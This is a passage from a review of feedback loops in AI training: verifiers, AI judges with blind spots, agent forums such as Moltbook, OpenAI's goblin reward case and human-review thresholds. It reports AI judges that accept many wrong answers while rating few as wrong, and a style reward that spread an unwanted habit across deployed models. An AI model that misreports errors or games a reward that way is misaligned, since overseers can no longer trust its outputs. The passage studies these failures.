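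The case for weak verification rests on *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), which argues that scaling up with synthetic data requires verification. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) reports that this theory sets conditions on how often a verifier accepts correct and incorrect labels. Under those conditions, a classifier can still become as accurate as possible, so an imperfect judge can be enough. But Yi and colleagues note that the theory treats errors as independent random noise added to yes-or-no labels. If wrong dates were scattered at random, a judge that was usually right would remove most of them. If the judge itself believes a wrong date, that error is not random in this sense, and its odds grow in every round, as in the filter model described earlier.

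### When stricter selection helps

Selection can also do more than remove errors. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) examines when a model learns more from a small selected dataset than from all the available data. It analyses a classifier trained on labels from a generator, with a second model, the pruner, choosing which examples to keep. Examples are "hard" if they lie close to the boundary between two classes and "easy" if they lie far from it.

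Keeping everything gave the lowest error in three of the four combinations of generator (strong or weak) and dataset (small or large). Keeping a small set of hard examples gave the lowest error only with a strong generator and a large dataset. If the developer has to discard a fixed share of the data, in theory it is better to keep hard examples when the generator is strong and easy ones when it is weak, provided that the pruner is excellent.

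Dohmatob and colleagues use this to explain an apparent conflict in published results on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems. A model trained on 1,000 examples selected from a pool of 59,000 scored 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for one trained on the whole pool. On the hardest questions, however, a model trained on 1,000 examples scored 28.4%, while one trained on a million scored 64.9%. They argue that the base model was already strong on typical problems but weak on the hardest ones. This is plausible, but the figures come from different papers and data collections, so dataset size was not the only difference.

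They also retrained an image classifier repeatedly on its own labels. Training on all examples made it worse, while training on hard, valid ones kept its accuracy stable. This supports strict selection as a defence against collapse, but the defence again depends largely on the selected examples being valid.

Even a perfect verifier can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou analysed one that accepts an answer whenever its error is below a threshold. When retraining updated only some of the model's parameters, a common way to save money, tightening the threshold reduced the model's error at first but then increased it because fewer examples were left to learn from. They also found that if the model's error is large compared with the randomness in its output, the verifier mostly accepts examples that the model already gets right. A generator that nearly always writes 1912 would learn little about the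 bridge from a perfect judge, since it would produce hardly any articles with the right date for the judge to approve.

Rejection also removes some subjects more than others. *CasualSynth* (2026) points out that a model fails more often on some cases, so discarding its failures can filter out rare events. It recommends asking the model to try again with feedback, which reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. Yi and colleagues avoided part of the problem by selecting a fixed share of images for each digit, because the easiest digits would otherwise have dominated.

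### What ties a verifier to the world

All of these results depend on what the verifier knows, and common verifiers get their knowledge from very different places.

| Verifier | What it checks against | What it can wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Axioms and rules of logic | A valid proof of a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended |
| Unit tests | A program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Code that fails on an input nobody tested |
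| Retrieval from sources | Documents | An error that the documents copied from one another |
| Reward model | Past human ratings | A false claim of a kind that raters liked |
| AI judge without sources | Patterns learned in training | A false claim it learned there |

The first two are mechanical checks. A program applies fixed rules, so its verdict doesn't depend on how convincing the text sounds. According to *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026), generating answers and filtering them with a proof checker, a compiler or tests is a highly reliable way to make training data. The paper contrasts this with loops that mainly recycle a model's own text, where errors reinforce themselves.

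Tests are only as good as the person or model that wrote them. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, cites research in which useful training data was lost because programs had to pass every model-written test. It also cites a finding that training can collapse when the verifier makes systematic errors.

Retrieval lets a judge check content against documents, which helped a great deal in Kumar and colleagues' tests. But a retrieved document may be wrong, or it may be an earlier output of the same generator, as when the bridge judge searched the article pool.

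Reward models and AI judges without sources are less able to check whether a particular claim is true. A model that filters its own writing is probably the weakest judge. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) argues that such a verifier inherits the generator's biases, so training on its selections may stagnate or cause drift without an outside check.

A program can check a sum, run code, or confirm that a quotation appears in the cited document. It can also compare the date in an article with a date in a database, but only if someone has already found the date and entered it correctly. The same limit applies to news reports, descriptions of places, and most claims about particular past events. No program can mechanically check whether a policy caused a fall in crime, what a poet meant by a line, or whether an essay is fair, because the answers depend on interpreting evidence.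 Forecasts can eventually be checked, but often long after the loop has trained on them.

Many articles mix both kinds of claim. A program might confirm every figure in a report on crime without checking the report's main conclusion, that a policy caused crime to fall. A developer who reports that content "passed verification" may be describing only the parts that were easy to verify.

### Stable output with a false claim in it

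A filter can prevent model collapse and still preserve a knowledge bubble. In the bridge loop, a judge could keep the pool readable and varied by rejecting clumsy, repetitive and self-contradictory articles, yet still approve 1912 more often than 1921. Measures of fluency and variety would look healthy, and the approval rate would rise because the generator would be writing more of what the judge accepts.

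Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how misleading a judge's figures can be. In their system, a cheap model answers a mathematics question and an AI judge checks the answer without seeing the answer key. If the judge rejects it, a second model supplies a replacement, and the cheap model trains on the replacements. In every round, the judge rated about 3% of the answers delivered to users as wrong, but checking against the key showed that 14% to 32% were. This was a single training run by a small company, but the gap is too large to be noise.

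A judge's blind spot is the share of wrong answers it accepts. For one fixed judge, this rose from 12% when the smallest cheap model wrote the answers to 55% when a much larger one did, probably because better models make subtler mistakes. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted need not rise as much. Stronger judges reduced the blind spot to 5–9% on harder problems, but one of them rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

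Accepted errors never produce a correction, so this kind of training has no direct way to remove them. The paper predicts that the error rate will level off at roughly:

lasting error ≈ initial error rate × initial blind spot

If a model is wrong 20% of the time and the judge misses 40% of those errors, about 8% of the answers stay wrong however long the training continues. Rajput and colleagues confirmed this only in a synthetic simulation. With real models, training on the corrections made the cheap model worse, so they never saw the error rate level off as predicted.

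The example with the average shows a way out of a bubble. If a person corrects the model from 10.5 to the true value of 10 but leaves the verifier alone, the model is back above 10.4 three rounds later. If the person instead lowers the verifier's bottom limit from 9 to 8, the midpoint becomes 10, and the loop converges to the truth without any new human-written data. Likewise, correcting a batch of articles about the bridge may help only for a while, but giving the judge the date from the archive changes every later round.

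Correcting the judge helps only if the loop still produces some correct answers for it to approve. In the three-answer example, 1921 still had a 4% share after ten rounds, so a judge that began to favour it could bring it back. Under the same update, an answer whose share has reached zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. If that happens to the right date, someone has to write an article that includes it.

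## What has been observed in agent communities and deployed models

Mathematical models and laboratory training runs show how a loop can settle on a judge's false belief. Observing this in public use would require documenting every step: a model states something false, a judge or reward favours the statement, the text returns to models, and later models make the statement more often. Most cases that researchers and companies have described so far contain only one or two of these steps.

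### Repeated use without retraining

Models can drift towards the same output without learning anything, just by working from each other's results. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (*Patterns*, 2025), Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau connected two models whose weights stayed fixed. Stable Diffusion XL turned a text prompt into an image, LLaVA described the image in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers did 700 runs of 100 rounds each, using 100 deliberately varied starting prompts at each of seven temperatures.

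One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents during a fragile peace deal. The images changed from what might be a politician in front of a newspaper to people reading in a library, and then to a luxurious room decorated in red. Across all runs, the change per round levelled off after about 20 rounds. Higher temperatures made each change larger, but the runs still ended in the same kinds of scene, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms. The researchers sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups and called the result "visual elevator music". Other combinations of image and description models behaved similarly. A separate image-and-caption loop in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) also settled within a few rounds.

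The abstract overstates the result by describing the final images as nearly identical. The 12 groups include sports, food and animals as well as cathedrals, and the clustering method divides any data into groups, however varied. Hintze and colleagues also acknowledge that the 50-word limit may amplify the convergence.

In *AI Is Causing Cultural Stagnation, Researchers Find*, Tangermann quotes the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal's point that the convergence came purely from repeated use, without new data or learning. The loop also had no judge to approve or reject outputs, and a picture of a lighthouse is neither true nor false. The study is evidence that details disappear when each model sees only the previous model's version, but it provides little evidence about false claims gaining approval.

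In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) added voting to agent discussions. In each trial, 12 agents with different personas discussed a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI content, for six rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a post of up to 180 characters, stated its position, and voted on up to five other posts. Some groups saw a feed of five posts from the previous round, ranked by the agents' likes. Control groups saw only the topic.

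The feed made the final posts slightly more alike in wording, by 0.008 in four small models and 0.011 in three larger ones on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The experiment can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of simply reading other agents' posts, because no group saw an unranked feed.

The researchers also tested whether the feed suppressed opinions. Six agents started on each side of the question, and the researchers measured what share of the agents on one designated side were still on that side at the end. With the small models, the feed lowered that share by 3.9 percentage points, mostly because of a 12.5-point drop with Qwen 3.5 4B. With the larger models, it fell by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The agents converged in wording, but not reliably in opinion.

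In other trials, hostile accounts argued for one side of the question. Four accounts making the same argument had no reliable advantage over one when the agents saw the same number of hostile posts. This is mildly reassuring about the bridge example, in which a judge finds 54 articles with the same wrong date. But each agent saw only one hostile post per round, so it never saw several accounts agree side by side.

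Usman and Williamson had also tried to track misinformation in an exploratory stage, but their measurements failed. A keyword search found no copies of the false claims, although agents had closely paraphrased them. A similarity score did not distinguish endorsements from rebuttals, and two AI judges agreed on only 43.6% of the labels. Anyone tracking a false claim through a community of agents will face the same difficulty.

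### A year of agents on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social network like X whose users are all language-model agents. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Each agent keeps a memory of its past posts and actions. It can search the web, look up trending posts, and like, reply to or follow other agents. Most agents begin with a backstory, a short text that sets their personality.

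Over the year, the agents' posts moved away from their backstories and became more similar to the posts of agents they were connected to. Agents already tended to follow others like themselves, so Hashemi and Macy measured how similarity changed with the length of a connection. Similarity grew about sixfold in a year, and it also grew among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence. But a change in the models that ran the platform could also have made posts more alike. A comparison with unconnected agents over the same months would help rule that out.

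One result comes close to a knowledge bubble. Yellowstone Park was among the most popular topics, and Hashemi and Macy grouped it with topics that people also discuss but for which the agents had "their own concepts (hallucinations)". Agents that keep reading and repeating invented ideas about a real place would complete several steps of the loop. But the evidence comes from a topic model, which groups posts by their content. It can show that agents often wrote about Yellowstone in an unusual way. It doesn't identify a false statement, trace it between agents, or distinguish a mistaken belief from a story the agents were making up together.

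### Moltbook and its human operators

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. People are supposed only to watch, while the agents post, comment and vote on one another's contributions. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) counted about 2.4 million posts and 992,000 comments by 175,000 agents in ten weeks. The agents run on models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. They can have memory files, but these usually don't hold everything an agent has read.

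Within days, posts in which agents founded a religion and declared hostility towards humanity attracted worldwide attention. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how much people were steering the agents. The agent software wakes each agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent that nobody prompts should post fairly evenly. The measure is:

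coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

For example, hypothetical gaps between posts of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a coefficient of variation of about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 20 hours have one of about 1.35. Li classed authors below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

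Irregular timing is indirect evidence of human prompting, since an unreliable server could also cause it. Li found no relation between irregular timing and promotional or task-like wording, which are other possible signs of prompting. A 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, gives better evidence. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, a much larger share than among all agents.

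Other evidence also points to human control. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, and the news site 404 Media, which found that people could post directly as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people bypassed the platform's checks to send spam. It also notes that an agent's owner writes the files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules, so an agent that posts on a perfectly regular schedule may still be promoting its owner's opinion.

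So Moltbook is less closed than its rules suggest, but people who steer agents to attract attention don't supply the kind of human judgement that removes errors. Their involvement also makes it hard to attribute any belief on the platform to the agents alone.

Claims also don't seem to travel far through conversations there. According to Li, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. The opening post's characteristics faded with a half-life of 0.58 reply levels in threads people had started and 0.72 in autonomous ones, which would leave about 30% and 38% after one level. A wrong date that disappears after two replies isn't gaining support in that thread, but the original post stays online, where other agents and web crawlers can find it.

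### Training a model on agents' posts

Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, tested what might happen if a later model learned from such posts. They collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook's first 12 days. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the posts at three strengths, each with more training and more adjustable parameters than the last. As a control, they trained the same model on an equal number of Reddit posts. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models that repeat common human misconceptions. The original model scored 36.6% on the version with one correct option per question.

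| Strength of training | After Moltbook posts | After Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% |

Training on Reddit posts lowered truthfulness scores nearly as much as training on AI-written text at the highest strength, and slightly more at the lowest. The paper gives no error margins for these scores, so the differences between the two may be due to chance. Most of the fall from 36.6% to 18.7% with AI-written text must therefore come from something the two kinds of training share, rather than from the text being AI-written.

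The control doesn't show what that is. Forum posts may contain many false claims, whoever writes them. Training a chatbot on raw posts may also weaken its ability to answer questions, in which case carefully edited articles might do similar damage. A third run on such articles would help separate these explanations. The Reddit sample has as many posts as the Moltbook data, but they may differ in length and subject. The experiment also used only one model and one test of truthfulness.

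The result also doesn't show that the model learned any particular falsehood from Moltbook, because TruthfulQA tests general misconceptions, not what the agents wrote. A more useful test for a knowledge bubble would question the model, before and after training, about false claims taken from the posts. Having a control was still an improvement on *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), another study of Moltbook, which had no human platform for comparison and identifies this as its most important gap in generalizing the results.

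Brach and colleagues conclude that data curators should treat Moltbook as about as risky as other unfiltered social media, but apply some extra checks. One of these concerns links, because Moltbook's agents linked to Moltbook itself more often than to any other site (13,352 links), which could lead web crawlers to collect more of the same material.

### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

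OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the clearest account of model output being fed back into the training of deployed models. It explains why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

The cause was a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, a playful style that users could select. OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks, some that mentioned goblins or gremlins and some that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, those that mentioned them received higher rewards. OpenAI doesn't say whether a model, a written rule or people assigned the rewards, so the case can't count as a documented failure of an AI judge.

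Responses written under the Nerdy instructions made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times as high as elsewhere. But the habit spread to responses without those instructions, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI also reused outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Rewarded outputs that mentioned goblins could therefore teach the habit again. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as words that the models overused.

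People noticed the problem before any automatic test detected it. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen several mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the check. The numbers didn't look alarming at first. After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, another investigation traced the problem to the Nerdy reward.

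OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding tool.

This is a habit of style rather than a false belief, since a model that calls a software fault a "little goblin" isn't claiming that goblins exist. The post is the company's own account, and it doesn't measure how much of the growth came from reusing outputs rather than directly from the reward. Even so, it documents a reward that favoured a pattern, outputs that returned as training data, and the pattern's growth across several deployed models. A reward that slightly favoured the date 1912 could in principle spread that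 date in the same way, and the error would be much harder to notice because a wrong date looks like any other and nobody would know to search for it.

### Chatbots that cite an AI-written encyclopedia

Factual claims can also circulate through search, without retraining. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by AI. When The Guardian gave GPT-5.2 more than a dozen prompts, the model cited Grokipedia nine times, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Tests Show ChatGPT’s GPT-5.2 Citing xAI’s AI‑Written Grokipedia on Niche Topics*. It did so mostly on obscure or sensitive subjects, such as Iranian politics and the historian Richard Evans, but not on the January 6 attack or the HIV/AIDS epidemic. OpenAI replied that the model draws on many public sources and uses safety filters to limit harmful links.

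When ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, one model's text reaches another model's answers. This is more of a concern on obscure subjects, because fewer human-written pages exist to contradict an error. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* adds that ChatGPT allegedly didn't always attribute the material properly, which would make it harder for readers to recognize an AI-written source. But a citation alone doesn't show that the cited statement was false, and a dozen or so prompts are too few to establish how often ChatGPT draws on Grokipedia.

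A claim is circular if a model produces it, a source repeats it, and a model then uses that source as support. The nearest well-traced example started with people. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes a claim in Grokipedia's original entry about her that her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She says this never happened and traces the claim to the Twitter Files, a series of reports based on Twitter's internal documents. Grokipedia's source was the commentator Mike Benz, and the writer Michael Shellenberger had included the claim in written testimony to Congress.

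A person who checked the encyclopedia against the congressional record would therefore have found apparent confirmation, although according to DiResta the two weren't independent. People already create this kind of circular support without AI, and here an AI-written page was added at the end. If a chatbot cited that page and another site then used the chatbot's answer as a source, models would have both written and repeated the claim. DiResta's example and the Guardian's tests each show part of that process, but for different claims.

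### False facts that a model learns from itself

The best evidence on training and false facts comes from a laboratory study, *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026), of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often reward such models only for the final answer. In the paper's illustration, a model writes in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts this, and gives the correct final answer, "Mount Everest". The reward makes the whole text more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

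Researchers trained six open models on two sets of 3,609 questions, one about stories and articles and the other about general knowledge. GPT-4.1-mini extracted false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question that included it and three other plausible options. The models chose a false statement 4.83 percentage points more often, on average, after training had rewarded it. For false statements about questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points.

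The models remembered statements they had retracted about as well as statements they hadn't, and the effect was strongest on the hardest questions. Between about 27% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false statement. The rewarded statements accompanied correct final answers, so even a judge that makes no mistakes about answers can reinforce false claims in text it doesn't check.

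The increase is modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that chooses a statement from a list wouldn't necessarily state it unprompted. But the measured probability of the model writing the false statement itself rose sharply after the rewarded update. The experiment took place within one training run. It didn't train a second model on the first one's output or test whether the errors would grow from one product to the next.

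| Case | How output returned | What favoured it | False claim followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image loop (Hintze and colleagues) | As the next prompt | Nothing | No |
| Voting agents (Usman and Williamson) | As posts to read | Agents' votes | Tried, but the measures failed |
| Chirper.ai (Hashemi and Macy) | As posts to read | Likes and trending posts | No, only unusual topics |
| Moltbook (Brach and colleagues) | As posts to read, and as training data in an experiment | Agents' votes on the platform | No |
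| Goblins (OpenAI) | As training data for deployed models | A reward for style | No, a habit of style |
| Grokipedia (DiResta and the Guardian's tests) | As search results | The chatbot's choice of sources | One, which came from people |
| Own hallucinations (Atmakuru and Goyal) | As rewarded text within one run | A reward for correct final answers | Yes, in the laboratory |

None of these cases shows a factual hallucination growing over several generations of deployed models, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. OpenAI could trace the goblins because users noticed an odd habit and the company could search its own training data, which outsiders can rarely do. To test for this convincingly, researchers would need to start with false claims that could only have come from a model, ask each successive model about them in the same words, and check whether the later models' training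 data contained the earlier models' answers.

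## How many human judgements are needed, and which outputs to send

People can look at only a small part of what a large loop produces. Adding them to the filter model gives a rough idea of how much they need to look at. Suppose people decide a fraction h of the cases and the AI judge decides the rest. As before, the judge accepts true claims at rate a and false claims at rate b. People accept them at rates A and B. Together they accept:

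true claims at rate (1 − h)a + hA

false claims at rate (1 − h)b + hB

The false share shrinks only if the second rate is lower than the first. Solving for h gives a threshold for the human share:

h > (b − a) / ((b − a) + (A − B))

The term b − a measures how strongly the judge favours false claims, and A − B measures how strongly people favour true ones. The judge from the earlier example accepts 80% of true claims and 88% of false ones. Suppose people accept 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The threshold is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.60), or about 12%.

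| Cases people decide | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False share after ten rounds, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 22% |
| 5% | 80.5% | 85.1% | 16% |
| 12% | 81.2% | 81.0% | about 10% |
| 20% | 82.0% | 76.4% | 5% |

With a human share of 5%, false claims still become the majority, but after 40 rounds instead of 24. At 20%, the share of false claims falls in every round.

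The threshold varies by claim. The judge in the bridge example approved 90% of articles with the wrong date, 1912, and 50% of those with the right one, 1921. With the same human raters, the threshold for that claim is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60), or 40%. If a judge accepts every copy of an error and rejects every correction, even perfect raters would have to decide more than half of the cases.

The AI judges whose acceptance rates appeared earlier favoured true claims on average, so their overall threshold is below zero, and human review is needed only for the errors they share with the generator. If a developer had people review a random 12% of all outputs, claims that the judge slightly favours would stop growing, but the odds of the wrong bridge date would still multiply by about 1.5 each round.

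Even 12% is a lot of work, because a loop that produces 100,000 posts per round would need 12,000 human decisions each round. A developer who can't collect that many can try to choose the cases better, or use the human decisions to improve the judge.

Better selection of outputs could greatly reduce the number of human reviews needed. In the example, a review lowers a false claim's chance of acceptance by 58 points, from 88% to 30%, but raises a true claim's chance by only 10 points. If people reviewed only false claims, reviewing 14% of them would stop the growth. With a false share of 10%, that is 1.4% of all output. No real selection rule could do this, because it would have to know which claims were false. If a rule were twice as likely to pick any given false claim as any given true one, people would have to review about 7% of all output. If it picked only true claims, they would have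 to review 80% of them.

### Labels that change the judge

A human decision on one article settles that case and can also serve as a training label that changes the judge's verdicts on thousands of others. In the example, the share of false claims the judge accepts only has to fall from 88% to below 80%. After that, the loop improves without further human decisions, as long as the judge and the generator stay the same.

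The number of labels needed depends on what the judge's errors have in common. If the judge accepts false claims because they are worded confidently, a modest number of corrected examples might teach it to ignore confidence on every subject. If it has memorized the wrong year for a bridge, such as 1912, a correction fixes only that error. A bubble of unrelated wrong facts would need a separate correction for each, unless the labels taught the judge a better procedure, such as consulting the town archive.

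Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested how far a few corrections can spread. They used two public collections of paired answers that people had compared: 161,000 pairs of chatbot replies and 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Their method divides the labelling between people and an AI judge:

1. GPT-4o marks the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those marks and then scores the same pairs. If it gives the answer GPT-4o chose a much higher score, the mark fits the general pattern. If the gap is small or negative, the mark is suspect.
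3. People label some of the suspect pairs. Where the gap is most negative, the system reverses GPT-4o's mark without asking anyone.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, with each one repeated four times, and on the AI marks that fit the pattern best. The process then repeats from the scoring in step 2.

With human labels on 6% of the chatbot pairs, the reward model chose the preferred answer in 89.6% of unseen pairs, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. On the summaries, human labels on 7% of the pairs raised the figure from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of labels on randomly chosen pairs helped only slightly.

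Xu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, this time starting from the marks of a weaker model, GPT-4o mini. On the chatbot pairs, accuracy began at 75.0%. Five rounds without human labels raised it to 75.7%, and five rounds with human labels, but without repeating them or leaving out doubtful AI marks, raised it to 75.8%. The full method reached 87.7%. The human labels therefore barely improved accuracy while the AI judge's mistakes kept their full weight in the training data.

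The figure of 6% is probably too optimistic, because a reward model had altered some of the "human" labels. Xu and colleagues thought many of the original labels were mistakes, so they trained a reward model on them and reversed the ones it disagreed with (25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels). They treated the result as the truth in all their experiments. Models trained on the revised labels did perform better, according to an AI judge. But labels that one reward model has made more consistent should be easier for another to predict.

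The method would also handle the bridge badly. If GPT-4o regularly preferred articles that say 1912, the reward model would learn this preference as part of the pattern. Those marks would look safe, so people would not see them outside a small safeguard check. An occasional mark in favour of 1921 would look like a mistake, and the system might reverse it automatically. In the safeguard check, users review fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, drawn from those where the AI marks look safest. This could expose a judge that was wrong about the whole task, but it would be unlikely to catch one wrong date.

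### When a fifth of the labels changes nothing

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, added correct answers to a loop that otherwise rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and gave the loop the correct answer to 20% of them. The results for the model with 8 billion parameters, averaged over six tests, were:

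| Source of the training labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 36.5% |
| Votes, with correct answers to a random 20% of problems | 35.5% |
| Votes, with correct answers to the 20% where votes were most scattered | 36.9% |
| Wang and colleagues' method, with correct answers to 20% | 43.6% |
| Correct answers to every problem | 44.6% |

Correcting a random fifth of the problems didn't help, because wrong votes on the rest kept reinforcing the model's errors. Training on only the corrected fifth worked better than training on all the problems.

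Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, sorts the problems into three groups. It uses the vote where a small classifier predicts that the vote is right. The developer supplies the correct answer where a wrong vote would do the most damage, and CARE drops the remaining problems. The classifier learns from the correct answers already collected, so each one also improves decisions about other problems. For the smallest model, correct answers to 40% of the problems were enough to match training with all of them.

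To measure the damage, CARE uses the way the training algorithm turns rewards into updates. For each problem, the algorithm takes the rewards of a group of answers, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, says how strongly to encourage or discourage each answer. The damage score is:

damage = distance between the advantages under the correct answer and the advantages under the vote

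In a hypothetical set of ten answers, five share a wrong result, three are right and two give other wrong results. The damage score is 5.75, close to the maximum of 6.32. If none of the ten is right, the score is 3.16. A correct label would then give every answer the same reward of zero, so it could stop the harmful update but couldn't encourage better answers.

CARE therefore favours problems that the model already solves some of the time. Asking a person to label the bridge's date would be worthwhile while 30% of the articles still gave 1921. If 1921 had disappeared, CARE would be more likely to drop the question. Dropping it would stop training from reinforcing 1912 but wouldn't bring the right date back.

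These labels came from an answer key, so they were more reliable than human ratings usually are. The experiment is strong evidence that adding a few good labels to a loop isn't enough if the loop keeps learning from everything else.

### Rules for choosing what people see

A sampling rule decides which outputs go to human raters. Four possible rules treat the bridge's wrong date very differently.

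| Rule | What people see | When they would see 1912, if every judge believed it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any output, with equal probability | As often as it occurs in the pool |
| Uncertainty | Outputs the judge is unsure about | Rarely, because the judge is sure |
| Disagreement | Outputs on which several judges differ | Almost never |
| Audience size | Outputs with the most readers | Only if the articles are popular |

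Random sampling wastes labels on easy cases, and most research aims to replace it. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compared several rules for choosing which pairs of answers to show raters when there is little money for labels. The best rule drew on Swiss chess tournaments, which match players with similar results, and chose the pairs likely to provide the most information.

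Ji, He and Gu (2024) ran an early test of the uncertainty rule in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 62,000 pairs of answers that already had preference labels. For each pair, the model predicted which answer was better. If the model's confidence was low, the program looked up the stored label. Otherwise, the program trained the model on the model's own prediction. With 32,000 lookups, about half of the available labels, the model averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.7 with all the labels and 57.3 before training.

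These differences in the average are small, but those on individual tests are larger. With only 16,000 lookups, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 27.9 before training to 20.4, while its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 40.4 to 48.4. So training a model on its own confident predictions doesn't always make it less truthful. But if the model is confident that the bridge opened in 1912, this method trains it on 1912 without looking up the label.

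Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report a much larger saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. With fewer than 20,000 human choices, they matched the performance that ordinary RLHF reached with 200,000. Their model writes 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks, all attached to the same reward model, predict which answer in each pair a person would choose, and the system sends a person the pair on which their predictions vary most. In one example, where the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the most useful pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", and the least useful was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

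Some of the saving comes from using fresh outputs. The ordinary method collects all its choices on the original model's answers, whereas the new one updates the model after every 64 choices and collects the next ones on the updated model's answers. The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation to a million choices. In the comparison, a reward model made the choices instead of people. That model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human ratings, also scored the results. The hundred networks share most of their parameters, so they may all repeat an error learned by the shared part.

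Choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality can also save labels, as choosing by uncertainty can, because such pairs are good training examples. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) introduced two rules for doing this in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They report results at least as good as those of fixed datasets, with as little as a sixth of the labels.

Clever selection may not work as well with real raters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mainly used computer-generated labels for simulated control tasks, such as moving through a maze. With labels from crowd workers, none of the methods learned the preferences well, and choosing cases by disagreement was no better than choosing at random. People are less consistent than a program, and a case that puzzles the model may puzzle them too. The crowd-worker test was small and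 its tasks were far removed from writing, but it is a reason to doubt that savings with simulated raters will carry over in full to real ones.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes methods that choose which rater to ask as well as which case to send. The choice of rater matters for factual claims because one person who can check the town archive is more useful than ten who can only judge whether an article sounds right.

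The value of a judgement also depends on what the rater is asked. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, studied a method that learns from the data how to divide a fixed budget between correct labels and comparisons of two outputs. Comparisons may not reveal an error that both outputs share. If two articles both give the wrong date, 1912, a rater who prefers one of them is choosing on style, and the reward model receives no signal that either is wrong. Asking whether the date is correct would at least give the rater a reason to check it.

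### Why some checks have to be random

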